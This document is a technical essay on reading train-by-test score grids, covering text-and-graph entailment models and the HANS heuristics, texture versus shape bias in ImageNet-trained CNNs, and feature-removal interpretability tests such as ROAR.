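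The most informative cell is the text model's score of 0.47 when given both text and graphs. Its input still included all the text, and the combined model scored 0.83 on the same strings, so they contained everything needed for a good score. Adding the graphs, which the text model could have ignored, lowered its score by 37 points. Similarly, the graph model fell 30 points, from 0.74 to 0.44, when sentences were added to its graphs.

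On HANS, these two models' label rates barely changed. Both were already answering "entailment" to nearly every example and had little room to do so more often, so the small change isn't a sign of robustness.

### Splitting the combined model's losses

The combined model's drops divide into retraining gain and mismatch loss as follows.

| Input removed | Drop | Retraining gain | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|
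| Graphs | 0.83 − 0.53 = 0.30 | 0.83 − 0.84 = −0.01 | 0.84 − 0.53 = 0.31 |
| Text | 0.83 − 0.36 = 0.47 | 0.83 − 0.74 = 0.09 | 0.74 − 0.36 = 0.38 |

A model trained only on sentences does slightly better than the combined model does with both inputs, and 31 points better than the combined model does with the same sentences alone. None of the combined model's 30-point drop without graphs therefore comes from losing information that a text model lacks, although the drop alone could suggest that graphs matter a great deal to the task. The combined model loses 47 points without text, and nine of those are a real advantage over training on graphs alone.

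That leaves mismatch losses of 31 and 38 points, which could come from reliance on the missing input or from disruption caused by the unfamiliar format. The text model's 37-point fall shows that an unfamiliar format can lower the score of a BERT model trained this way by more than 31 points. It doesn't show how much of the combined model's 31-point loss came from disruption, because the two models faced different changes. The text model received long strings in a notation it had never trained on, while the combined model received ordinary English without the graph. The second change looks milder, but nobody has measured its effect here. Running the combined model with the same dummy graph for every pair would have helped separate the two explanations, but Min and colleagues report no such test.

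On HANS, the combined model tends to reject pairs whenever it receives sentences, with or without graphs. Its rate of "entailment" answers rose only from 0.13 to 0.25 when the graphs were removed, but to 0.85 when the text was removed. If the content of the graphs had caused the rejections, removing the graphs should have restored most of the "entailment" answers. Training with graphs seems to have changed how the model handles text, which is different from consulting the graph at test time. Min and colleagues also connect the tendency with text, and say that its cause is hard to pinpoint. In their example, the premise is "Clearly the bankers waited" and the hypothesis is "The bankers waited". The hypothesis graph is the premise graph with one node removed, and the model still answers "non-entailment".

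### Can a model use either input alone?

All four mismatched MNLI scores are above the 0.33 expected from random guessing. Min and colleagues conclude that models can draw on both text and graphs "despite noise from unseen form".

The 0.36 cell should be compared with the score from always choosing the most common label, which is higher than the score from random guessing because the labels in this development set aren't perfectly balanced. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) gives that score as 35.45%. Allowing for rounding, the combined model beats it by about one point at most. The model may be doing something similar to always choosing one label, since it labels 85% of HANS pairs as entailment when it has only graphs. The share of each label it gave on MNLI would show whether it is, but the paper on the combined model doesn't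 include this. The cell is therefore not good evidence that the combined model can use a graph without the text.

The other three scores, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.53, are too high for a model that gives every pair the same label, so something in the input still affects the answers, but it is unclear what. Poliak and colleagues trained a model on only the hypotheses, and it scored 55.5% on the same pairs, which is higher than every mismatched score in the grid. A model could therefore reach 0.53 by reacting to words that are typical of one label, without comparing the two sentences.

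The matched scores of 0.84 and 0.74 are the best evidence that both inputs are usable. They come from two separate sets of models, each trained on one input, so they don't establish that the combined model learned to use both.

### Are graphs harder to use than text?

Min and colleagues also infer that graph information is "more difficult to acquire and use than text input". They cite the combined model's lower score on graphs alone (0.36, against 0.53 on text alone) and the graph model's lower matched score (0.74, against 0.84).

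The matched scores support a version of this claim. With the same architecture and number of passes, BERT learned less from linearised graphs than from sentences. The graphs' difficulty could be the cause, but so could information missing from them, parser errors or BERT's pretraining on English. We can't tell these causes apart from a ten-point gap, and more training on the notation might close part of it.

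The combined model's scores add little evidence about which input it relies on. Ten of the 17 points between 0.53 and 0.36 come from the gap between the two matched scores. The other seven come from the difference between the mismatch losses, which are 38 points without text and 31 without graphs. That difference could mean that the model relies more on text, or that an input without sentences disrupts it more.

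### The variable-overlap shortcut

The graph model labels 98% of HANS pairs as entailment, slightly more than the text model does. Min and colleagues suggest that the graph model learned a new shortcut from the graphs' node names, which they call variables. Their example has the premise "The judge and the president advised the scientist". The parser represents a judge as a person who holds a certain role, so it uses three nodes for the judge alone, named p, h and j.

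| Sentence | Node names | Who advises | Who receives advice | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | a, a2, p, h, j, p2, h2, p3, s | judge and president | scientist | |
| "The judge advised the scientist" | a, p, h, j, s | judge | scientist | entailment |
| "The scientist advised the judge" | a, s, p, h, j | scientist | judge | non-entailment |

Both hypotheses use the same five names, all of which occur in the premise. If overlapping names usually go with entailment in the training data, a model could learn to answer "entailment" whenever the names overlap, and would get the last pair wrong. It would do this without using the graph's role labels, which show who advises whom and so contain the information needed for the right answer.

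This explanation is reasonable, but other shortcuts explain the same behaviour equally well. The hypotheses share concepts as well as node names with the premise, so the old lexical overlap rule, applied to "judge", "scientist" and "advise", would give the same answers. Min and colleagues consider the two narrower HANS rules less likely because the graph model never receives stretches of text. But a rule about unbroken stretches would work on linearised graphs almost as it does on sentences. For example, the graph string for "The bankers waited" is, except for its final bracket, identical to the beginning of the string for "Clearly the bankers waited".

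Node names also seem a weak clue on their own. They usually come from a concept's first letter, so "boy" and "banker" would both be b, and unrelated sentences will often share several names. A simple count, like the one McCoy and colleagues did for shared words, would show whether shared names predict entailment in MNLI, but Min and colleagues don't report one.

They do cite the grid in support. Models trained on one input label more than 96% of HANS pairs as entailment even when they receive both inputs. But one of those models is the text model, at 0.97, which was trained without node names. A high rate in that column therefore can't indicate a shortcut specific to graphs. A direct test would give every node a random new name, consistent within each graph but different between premise and hypothesis. This would remove the overlap in names without changing the meaning. If the graph model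 then answered "entailment" much less often, that would suggest the overlap was responsible, although the unfamiliar names might also disrupt the model's predictions. Training another graph model on randomly renamed graphs would avoid that problem.

### The correlation between label biases

Min and colleagues also report that in mismatched evaluation, models that lean towards entailment on MNLI lean towards it on HANS too, with an R² of 0.87 and a slope of 0.6. An R² of 0.87 means that a straight-line fit on one quantity accounts for 87% of the variation in the other. They don't give the number of data points or the MNLI label rates.

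The grid has four mismatched cells. With four points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would produce an R² of 0.87 or higher about 7% of the time. The HANS rates in those cells are 0.97, 0.99, 0.85 and 0.25. A straight line nearly always fits such data well if the outlier is also far from the other points on the second measure. The R² then mostly reflects a single cell, the combined model tested on text. Counting the ten seeds separately would give 40 points, but still only four conditions.

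The matched cells don't follow the pattern. A model that gets 83% or 84% of MNLI right can't be strongly biased towards one label there, yet on HANS the matched rates for text and for both inputs are 0.96 and 0.13. A model can therefore be biased towards one label on HANS without a similar bias on MNLI. The correlation fits the idea that unfamiliar input biases a model towards one label on any dataset, but four cells are too few to establish it.

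### Prompting GPT-4o

Min and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o, which was far behind the best models by late 2026. They asked it whether the hypothesis followed from the premise and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. GPT-4o wasn't trained specifically in any of the three settings, so its scores form one row with no matched cell from which to calculate a mismatch loss.

| Input in the prompt | MNLI | HANS |
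|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Text and graphs | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Graphs | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Adding five worked examples to the prompt changed these scores by at most three points. The paper's chance figure for MNLI, 0.33, doesn't fit a task with two answers. No label covers more than 35.45% of the pairs, so answering "No" every time would score at least 0.64. GPT-4o scored only a little higher, 0.68, from graphs alone.

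Adding graphs to the text made GPT-4o answer "No" on 2,274 more pairs in MNLI and 1,759 more in HANS. Min and colleagues attribute this to graphs exaggerating differences in wording. For example, "Everything you're looking for is available" and "everything can be found" mean nearly the same thing, but the graphs of the sentences containing them score only 27.7 out of 100 on a version of Smatch.

Combining these counts with the accuracies shows where the extra "No" answers fell. On MNLI, roughly 1,900 of the 2,274 were on entailed pairs, where "No" is wrong, and these made up more than half of all the entailed pairs in the set. On HANS, assuming the experiment used all 30,000 pairs, roughly 1,600 of the 1,759 were on non-entailed pairs, where "No" is right. So on HANS the graphs changed GPT-4o's answers mostly on pairs it had been getting wrong, rather than making it more negative on all pairs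 alike. A model that used the role labels would show this pattern, but so might one that reacted to any visible difference between two graphs, because the entailed and non-entailed pairs in HANS come from different templates, and their graphs may differ by different amounts.

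## Unequal transfer between image sets: texture and shape

In the entailment experiment, scores fell sharply whichever way the format changed. An older grid of results from image recognition shows a large fall in only one direction, and Geirhos and colleagues used that difference as evidence of which visual cue a network had learned. They wanted to know whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. CNNs scan an image with small learned filters and combine the results over many layers.

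They trained a CNN called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced. The scores are top-5 accuracies, the percentage of images for which the correct category is among the network's five best guesses. Random guessing would score 0.5%.

| Top-5 accuracy (%) | Test on ImageNet | Test on Stylized-ImageNet |
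|---|---|---|
| **Train on ImageNet** | 92.9 | 16.4 |
| **Train on Stylized-ImageNet** | 82.6 | 79.0 |

The ImageNet network loses 76.5 points on stylised images. Calderon and colleagues' arithmetic for changes of subject matter can also split this loss into two parts. Stylised images are harder even for a network trained on them, which accounts for 13.9 points (92.9 − 79.0), and the other 62.6 come from the transfer. Transfer in the opposite direction lowers the score by only 10.3 points (92.9 − 82.6), and the network trained on stylised images scores higher on photographs than on stylised images.

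### How stylised images lose their texture as a clue

Geirhos and colleagues use "texture" to mean a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur or a wall of identical bottles. They use "shape" to mean the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

Stylized-ImageNet contains every ImageNet picture redrawn in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The program that redraws them passes the photograph and the painting through a network, adjusts the photograph's internal features to have the same average and spread as the painting's, and turns the result back into a picture. The photograph's layout mostly survives, but the painting's brushwork and colours cover its surfaces, so a lemur keeps its outline but not the texture of its fur. Texture no longer predicts the category, because it comes from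 a random painting.

### The inference from one-way transfer

The argument that the ImageNet network relies on texture goes like this:

1. In photographs, texture and shape both predict the category.
2. In stylised images, shape still predicts it and texture doesn't.
3. A network that learns to classify stylised images must therefore use shape. Photographs contain shape too, so this network should also do well on them, and it does.
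4. A network trained on photographs could have learned either cue. If it had learned shape, it should do well on stylised images.
5. It does badly on them, so it must have learned texture.

The transfer from stylised images to photographs is evidence that the visual difference between the two sets does not alone explain the failure in the other direction. If it did, one would expect both transfers to fail.

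Step 4 is the weak one. A network might find shapes from the clean edges in photographs but lose them under brushstrokes because the input is unfamiliar. The good transfer in the other direction doesn't rule this out, because the stylised set is far more varied. Robotics researchers use this kind of variety deliberately. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes training a network on simulated scenes with random textures, lighting and camera positions so that it also works on real camera images. Similarly, a network trained on thousands of painting styles may process a photograph as one more style, while a network trained only on photographs hasn't been exposed to that variety. This would produce the same unequal grid whichever cue the ImageNet network uses.

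### BagNets: limiting how much of the image a network can combine

The argument also depends on step 2, so Geirhos and colleagues checked whether small patches of a stylised image still reveal its category. They used BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) built by modifying ResNet-50 in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. A BagNet computes how strongly each small square patch of an image suggests each category, then averages the results over the image. It ignores where the patches are, so it can't learn that a head belongs above a body. The images are 224 pixels wide, so a patch of 33 by 33 pixels covers about 2% of one.

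| Network | ImageNet to itself | ImageNet to stylised | Stylised to itself | Stylised to ImageNet | Cost of transfer to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 | 10.3 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 | 33.4 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 59.1 |

(The last column is the first score minus the fourth.)

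With 9-pixel patches, a BagNet gets 70% on photographs but only 10% on stylised images, even after training on stylised images. Stylisation therefore removes most of the useful information in very small patches. The last column shows that networks trained on stylised images lose less accuracy on photographs when they can combine more of the image, a pattern Geirhos and colleagues don't discuss. This would be expected if stylised training teaches networks to use larger structures.

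But 33-pixel patches are enough for 48.9% accuracy on stylised images, so these images keep a good deal of local information. Some of it is probably small-scale shape. Brendel and Bethge looked at the patches that counted most for each category and found that their networks recognised flamingos by their beaks and tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers of the angler holding them up. Every BagNet also transfers better from stylised images to photographs than from photographs to stylised images, so the unequal pattern doesn't require a network that recognises whole outlines.

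The comparison is also flawed because all the networks trained on stylised images started from weights already trained on ImageNet. The 82.6% therefore comes from a network that had seen photographs first. The BagNet results suggest that this matters less than it might seem. The 9-pixel BagNet was also pretrained on ImageNet, but its ImageNet score fell from 70.0% to 10.9% after stylised training, so it kept little of what it had learned from photographs. ResNet-50 might have kept more. Training a network on stylised images from scratch would show how much the pretraining matters.

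### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues found that their networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. They pointed out that CNNs perform poorly after any large change in image statistics, so these low scores don't necessarily mean that the networks ignore shape. For the same reason, the 16.4% doesn't necessarily mean that either.

Their answer was a test in which both cues are present and disagree. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures, all from 16 everyday categories, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Faced with the cat in elephant skin, a network can answer "cat", "elephant" or something else. An unfamiliar style might well increase the number of answers that are neither, but there is no obvious reason why it should favour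 "elephant" over "cat". The score ignores the answers that are neither:

```
shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)
```

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet. The test images were made with a different style-transfer program than the training images, so the increase didn't come only from learning the quirks of one program.

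Later work found problems with the images, and several of these problems favour texture in networks or shape in people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that the texture fills the background as well as the object, so there is more of it to detect. This fits a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, in which the networks' texture bias was less pronounced when the textures were pasted inside silhouettes on a white background. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports an independent experiment with images of this kind. Burgert and colleagues also point out that people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

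The textures may be hard for people to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues asked another group to ignore shape and report the texture, but they still answered mostly by shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find it very hard to ignore shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reanalysed the data and found that this group named the right texture for only 14.2% of images, against 6.25% for guessing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured how far people agreed on what they saw, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. Part of the human shape bias is therefore probably due to poor textures. The implications for the networks are less clear, because they may recognise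 textures that people can't.

### Does a forced choice measure reliance?

A conflict image works like a swap test. If replacing a cat's fur with elephant skin changes the network's answer from "cat" to "elephant", the network relies on texture. But we can't tell from this result how many ordinary photographs the network would still recognise without texture, or whether it also relies on shape.

Suppose a network gives 6 points to the category that matches an image's texture and 5 points to the one that matches its shape. It chooses the texture category for every conflict image, so its shape bias is 0%. If the texture is missing, the shape category still gets 5 points and the texture category gets 0, so the network could recognise every object from shape alone.

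The ratio also doesn't measure how often either cue works. In Hermann and colleagues' tests, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 gave the shape category for 11.7% of conflict images and the texture category for 48.4%, which makes its shape bias 19.5%. It gave neither for the remaining 40%. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. When they stored ResNets' numbers at lower and lower precision, the shape bias on the conflict images rose even as ImageNet accuracy fell.

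The choice of which answers to allow also has a large effect. The original test counts only the 16 everyday categories, although the networks learned 1,000. Kim and colleagues averaged over many ImageNet-trained CNNs and found 4% shape answers and 21% texture answers when the networks could use all their categories, but 20% and 30% when the choice was restricted. Texture answers are more common in both cases, but the shape bias calculated from those averages rises from 16% to 40% with no change in the networks or the images.

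### Where the texture bias comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. They trained networks from scratch on conflict images, some to classify the shape and others the texture. The cleanest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because the two tasks then differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Texture bias therefore seems to come mainly from training on ImageNet.

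One cause of the reliance on texture is random cropping, a standard way to get more out of the training photographs. The network is trained on random crops, some as small as 8% of the picture, which cut up an object's outline but leave patches of its texture whole. Training on centre crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues then used larger random crops, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer. Together these changes brought the shape bias to 62.2% without any stylised images, though the share of ImageNet photographs the network classified correctly on its first guess fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

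Their results also include a direct check on step 4 of the argument. The network with a shape bias of 62.2% scored 28.4% (top-5) on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 17.0% for the ordinary network. Most of its decisions between the two cues matched the shape, but it failed on most stylised images. A low score on Stylized-ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a network relies more on texture than on shape.

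Networks that usually classify images by texture still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and trained a simple classifier on the output of its last convolutional layer. The classifier identified the shape in 66.2% of conflict images and the texture in 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, made the same point with a different experiment. They took a smaller network trained on photographs from 20 ImageNet categories, kept all its filters fixed, and used stylised images to retrain only the numbers that rescale and shift the filters' outputs. Accuracy on stylised images rose from 42% to 68%, so much of the original failure can't have been due to missing shape detectors. They conclude that the network had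 learned shape features but gave them little weight. Retraining may also have corrected for the unusual statistics of stylised images, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, the low transfer score understated what the network had learned about shape.

The same paper supports the idea that variety explains part of the stylised network's success. Mummadi and colleagues also trained a network on line drawings extracted from the photographs, which contain contours and almost no texture. It gave more shape answers to conflict images than the stylised network did (193 against 156 out of 400). But on photographs with added noise, blur or fog, its accuracy averaged 62.0%, against 77.6% for the stylised network and 64.7% for one trained on photographs alone. If using shape explained the stylised network's accuracy on altered images, the line-drawing network should have been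 at least as accurate.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

Researchers can measure how much ordinary recognition depends on a cue by weakening that cue, leaving the others as intact as possible, and measuring the remaining accuracy. Burgert and colleagues did this with 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. To weaken shape, they cut each picture into square tiles and shuffled them, using a 3×3 grid to disturb the overall shape and a 6×6 grid to disturb the shapes of parts. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

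| Accuracy kept (%) | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance considerably. They also found that the features networks rely on vary with the subject matter. Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures lost much more performance when texture was weak, and those trained on medical images were more sensitive to the loss of colour.

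The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable than it appears in the table, because shuffling removes more of the shape than smoothing removes of the texture. Burgert and colleagues' image measurements show that the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape. We should therefore expect shuffling to cause a larger loss even in a network that relies on both equally. Shuffling also creates false edges between tiles, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

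Another problem with treating the 27.6% as a sign of reliance on shape is the size of the tiles. In a 6×6 grid each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch fits inside one tile in only about 2% of its positions. Rearranging the tiles would therefore cut up and rejoin nearly all the patches a BagNet uses, even though a BagNet ignores how its patches are arranged. The test can't easily distinguish a network that uses the shapes of parts from one that uses mid-sized pieces of texture.

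Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two treatments on a common scale. They describe every picture with a fixed set of measurements that involves no trained neural network. They then compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, for the clean pictures and for the altered ones:

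```
damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(clean)
```

Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to weaken texture and warped them to disturb shape, each at many strengths, and compared accuracy where the damage was similar. A damage of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before the change. All five of their CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which is the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' result and suggests that they rely more on texture.

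The result may have reversed because Jiang and colleagues also replaced tile shuffling with warping, which creates no false edges, rather than because of the common scale. In a preliminary test at a single setting of each treatment, before they matched the damage, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. The choice of treatment therefore seems to matter at least as much as the matching. Blur also softens contours, so it removes some shape along with the texture.

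Kim and colleagues avoid both conflict and suppression by showing each cue separately. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries, and made images showing only the shape or only the texture. They then recorded how high each network ranked the right category. On this test, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 49%, compared with 77% on the original conflict images. This nearly even result reflects what the network can recognise, but it also depends on using equal numbers of shape and texture categories, and ImageNet as a whole may have a different mix.

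These reassessments haven't displaced the original claim. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija, 2026) takes the texture bias of CNNs as given and proposes a network design to reduce it, starting from a ResNet-50 with a texture bias of 55% on that paper's images. Conflict images also remain a standard measure. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses them and reports that training with language makes networks rely more on shape, and *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses them alongside shuffled tiles.

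As of late 2026, the critics mostly accept that ImageNet-trained CNNs tend to follow texture in the original conflict images, but dispute what that means for ordinary photographs. The two suppression studies differ on which cue matters more in such photographs, and neither removes one cue cleanly. The unequal grid can't resolve this disagreement, because a network that uses shape but can't detect it under brushstrokes would produce the same low score as a network that uses only texture.

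## Missing information or unfamiliar input

The ImageNet network may have scored low on stylised pictures because they lacked information it was using, or because its training had never included that kind of input. The mismatch loss has the same two possible explanations. Both can apply at once, and the score measures only their combined effect.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of information "deletion" and the model's reaction to the replacement "spoofing." A replacement can mislead a model by making one example look like another, as a wrong graph might. It can also create a combination that no training example contained, such as a full sentence beside an empty graph field. The text model that Min and colleagues tested is a clear example of unfamiliar input, since its score fell from 0.84 to 0.47 even though its input still included every sentence.

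Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a simple example of a model answering an input unlike anything in its training. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and researchers then test how much each word matters by replacing it with BERT's mask token, the symbol that stands for a hidden word. Every test input is then a single mask token. The training data contained no such input, so the model's answer depends largely on things like its starting weights and the random seed.

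Hase and colleagues also object to the usual way of stating the problem. They argue that, for one particular trained model, the prediction clearly changed because part of the input was replaced. The difficulty is in interpreting that change, because people expect a measure of importance to reflect what the model learned from its data, while a test on unfamiliar input partly measures the effect of the random seed.

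### ROAR: remove and retrain

One way to make the altered input familiar is to train a new model on it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) on this idea. (Sara Hooker, its first author, is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) They wanted to compare methods that rank the pixels of a picture by their importance to a network's decision. The common practice was to delete the top-ranked pixels and see how far the network's accuracy fell, with a larger fall counting in the method's favour. ROAR adds a training step:

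1. Train a ResNet-50, then use the method under test to rank the pixels in every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from random weights on the altered training pictures, five for each method and percentage.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower it is, the better the ranking.

As a control, Hooker and colleagues also replaced pixels at random. This gave the result that best shows why retraining matters.

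| ImageNet test pictures | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Trained on unaltered pictures | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced at random | Trained on unaltered pictures | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced at random | Retrained on altered pictures | 63.53% |

The identity for splitting a drop in score applies here too. The original network lost 76.18 points, but a retrained network scored only 13.15 points below the original's score on clean pictures. The other 63.03 points, more than four fifths of the drop, are mismatch loss. Under ROAR, which retrains the network after deleting pixels, three common ranking methods did no better than a random ranking, although they had seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues deleted pixels without retraining.

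### A retrained model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different network from the one whose decisions the ranking was meant to explain. Hase and colleagues make this their main reply to the argument for retraining. The retrained network's 63.53% accuracy shows how much information about the category remains in a tenth of the pixels of ImageNet images, but it doesn't show that the original network used those pixels.

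Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data shows this difference. Their data had 16 features, only four of which contained any signal about the label, and strong random noise shared by all 16 obscured that signal. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. The accuracy of the model they had already trained fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues draw a different lesson from this result, concluding that retraining gave the right answer, since those 12 features are uninformative.

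But the trained model was a least-squares fit, and such a model can use a feature with no signal to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other features. The algebra gives the 12 features nonzero weights, so the trained model did rely on them, in the sense that changing their content changed its answers. The retrained models could do without them because four features are enough to cancel the noise among themselves. Both results were therefore correct, the rapid fall as a description of the trained model and the flat line as a description of the data.

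The gain from retraining in a train-by-test grid likewise describes the task, so learning how an existing model uses its graph requires testing that model.

### Better ROAR scores without better explanations

ROAR has a further problem even as a way to compare explanations. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an importance map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model. Their example has two inputs, each a coin flip, and the label equals the first. Some models use the first input and others use the second.

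A faithful map marks whichever input the model uses. If that is the first input, ROAR removes it, and a retrained model can only guess and scores 50%. If it is the second, the retrained model scores 100%, because the first input still reveals the label. Over equal numbers of both kinds of model, the faithful map averages 75%. A map that marks the first input regardless of which one the model uses always gets 50%. ROAR counts lower scores as better, so it ranks this map above the faithful one.

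Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real networks. They blurred importance maps with two standard filters that used neither the network nor the picture, so the blurring couldn't add information about the network. It still lowered the retrained accuracy, which improves the ROAR score, in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 of 81 with the other. These counts don't measure the size of the changes, some of which were small.

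The explanation seems to be the shape of the removed area. On a set of photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues deleted either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area, neither of which depends on the network. With half the picture gone, retrained networks scored 71.0% after scattered deletion and 28.2% after the rectangle. With 90% gone, they scored 62.0% and 5.3%. Deleting scattered pixels leaves neighbours that show almost the same thing, while deleting a block removes whole parts of the bird. Blurring a map makes its top-ranked pixels clump into blocks.

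The removed area can also distort the result in the other direction. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), citing earlier work in *F-Fidelity*, point out that a bird-shaped hole still identifies a bird, so a retrained network may learn to classify the holes. They propose a procedure that takes less computation than retraining. They briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts hidden, then hide no more than that amount during the test.

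To compare the procedures, they mixed known amounts of noise into a set of importance maps and checked whether each procedure could rank the maps by quality. They measured this with a correlation, where −1 means the correct order and 1 the exact reverse. On one image set, with maps from a method called Grad-CAM, ROAR scored 0.99, deletion without retraining 0.81 and their own procedure −0.60. ROAR did better with another kind of map (−0.66), but their procedure ranked those maps perfectly.

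### What to put in place of a missing input

To test the original model, researchers need to replace the missing input with something. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs, and treats the choice of replacement as one of three decisions that define each method. Every replacement involves an assumption, and some of these assumptions are harder to justify for meaning graphs.

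| Replacement | What it assumes | Difficulty with meaning graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros, a blank or an average | The model treats this value as "no information" | The combined model never trained with a blank graph |
| A value from the conditional distribution | Researchers know which values fit the rest of the input | A parser gives each sentence only one graph |
| The least harmful constant | Some constant is nearly neutral for this model | Researchers must search for it separately for each model |
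| A blank, after training with blanks | Training with blanks leaves the model's use of its inputs unchanged | The two inputs overlap, so the model can easily learn to switch between them |

Zeros and averages are convenient replacements for missing input, but they may not be neutral to the model. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Sui and colleagues list a learned vector as another way to represent a missing input, but a model can learn one only if some of its training examples lack that input. For tables of data, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, use the median of each numerical column. For categorical columns, they use the most common category, so that the replacement is always a value that could really occur.

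Hase and colleagues measured how much the method of removing words from text affects a model's performance. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with ten seeds each on two datasets, then removed the same random words in five ways. Hiding words from the model's attention mechanism and replacing them with the mask token reduced performance the least. RoBERTa scored up to 4.7 points lower when the words were cut out entirely than when they were hidden. BERT scored up to 10.5 points lower when they were replaced with zeros than with the mask token. Because the missing words were the same each time, these differences come from the removal method. BERT's pretraining included mask tokens, which probably helped.

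### Sampling a plausible replacement

A more ambitious approach is to fill the gap with a replacement drawn from its conditional distribution given the rest of the input, so that the altered example looks like real data. Hase and colleagues' fifth method used a language model to propose words for the gaps and averaged the classifier's predictions over the proposals. Even with these plausible replacements, it was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. A word that fits the context can still differ from the missing one and mislead the classifier.

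Conditional sampling also changes what the test measures. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to use people's age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict whether they would die within five years. They then divided the credit for each prediction among the variables, including body mass index, which the model had never received. When they sampled missing values conditionally, body mass index got some of the credit because it is correlated with waist size. When they ignored such correlations in replacing values, it got none.

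Chen and colleagues don't conclude that conditional sampling is wrong. In another test, they simulated a drug response determined by 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional method found more of the 40. They call this method "true to the data", which suits someone who wants to learn about biology. An applicant refused a loan needs an answer that is "true to the model", because the decision will change only if an input that the bank's model uses changes. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), experts still disagree about which approach should be the default.

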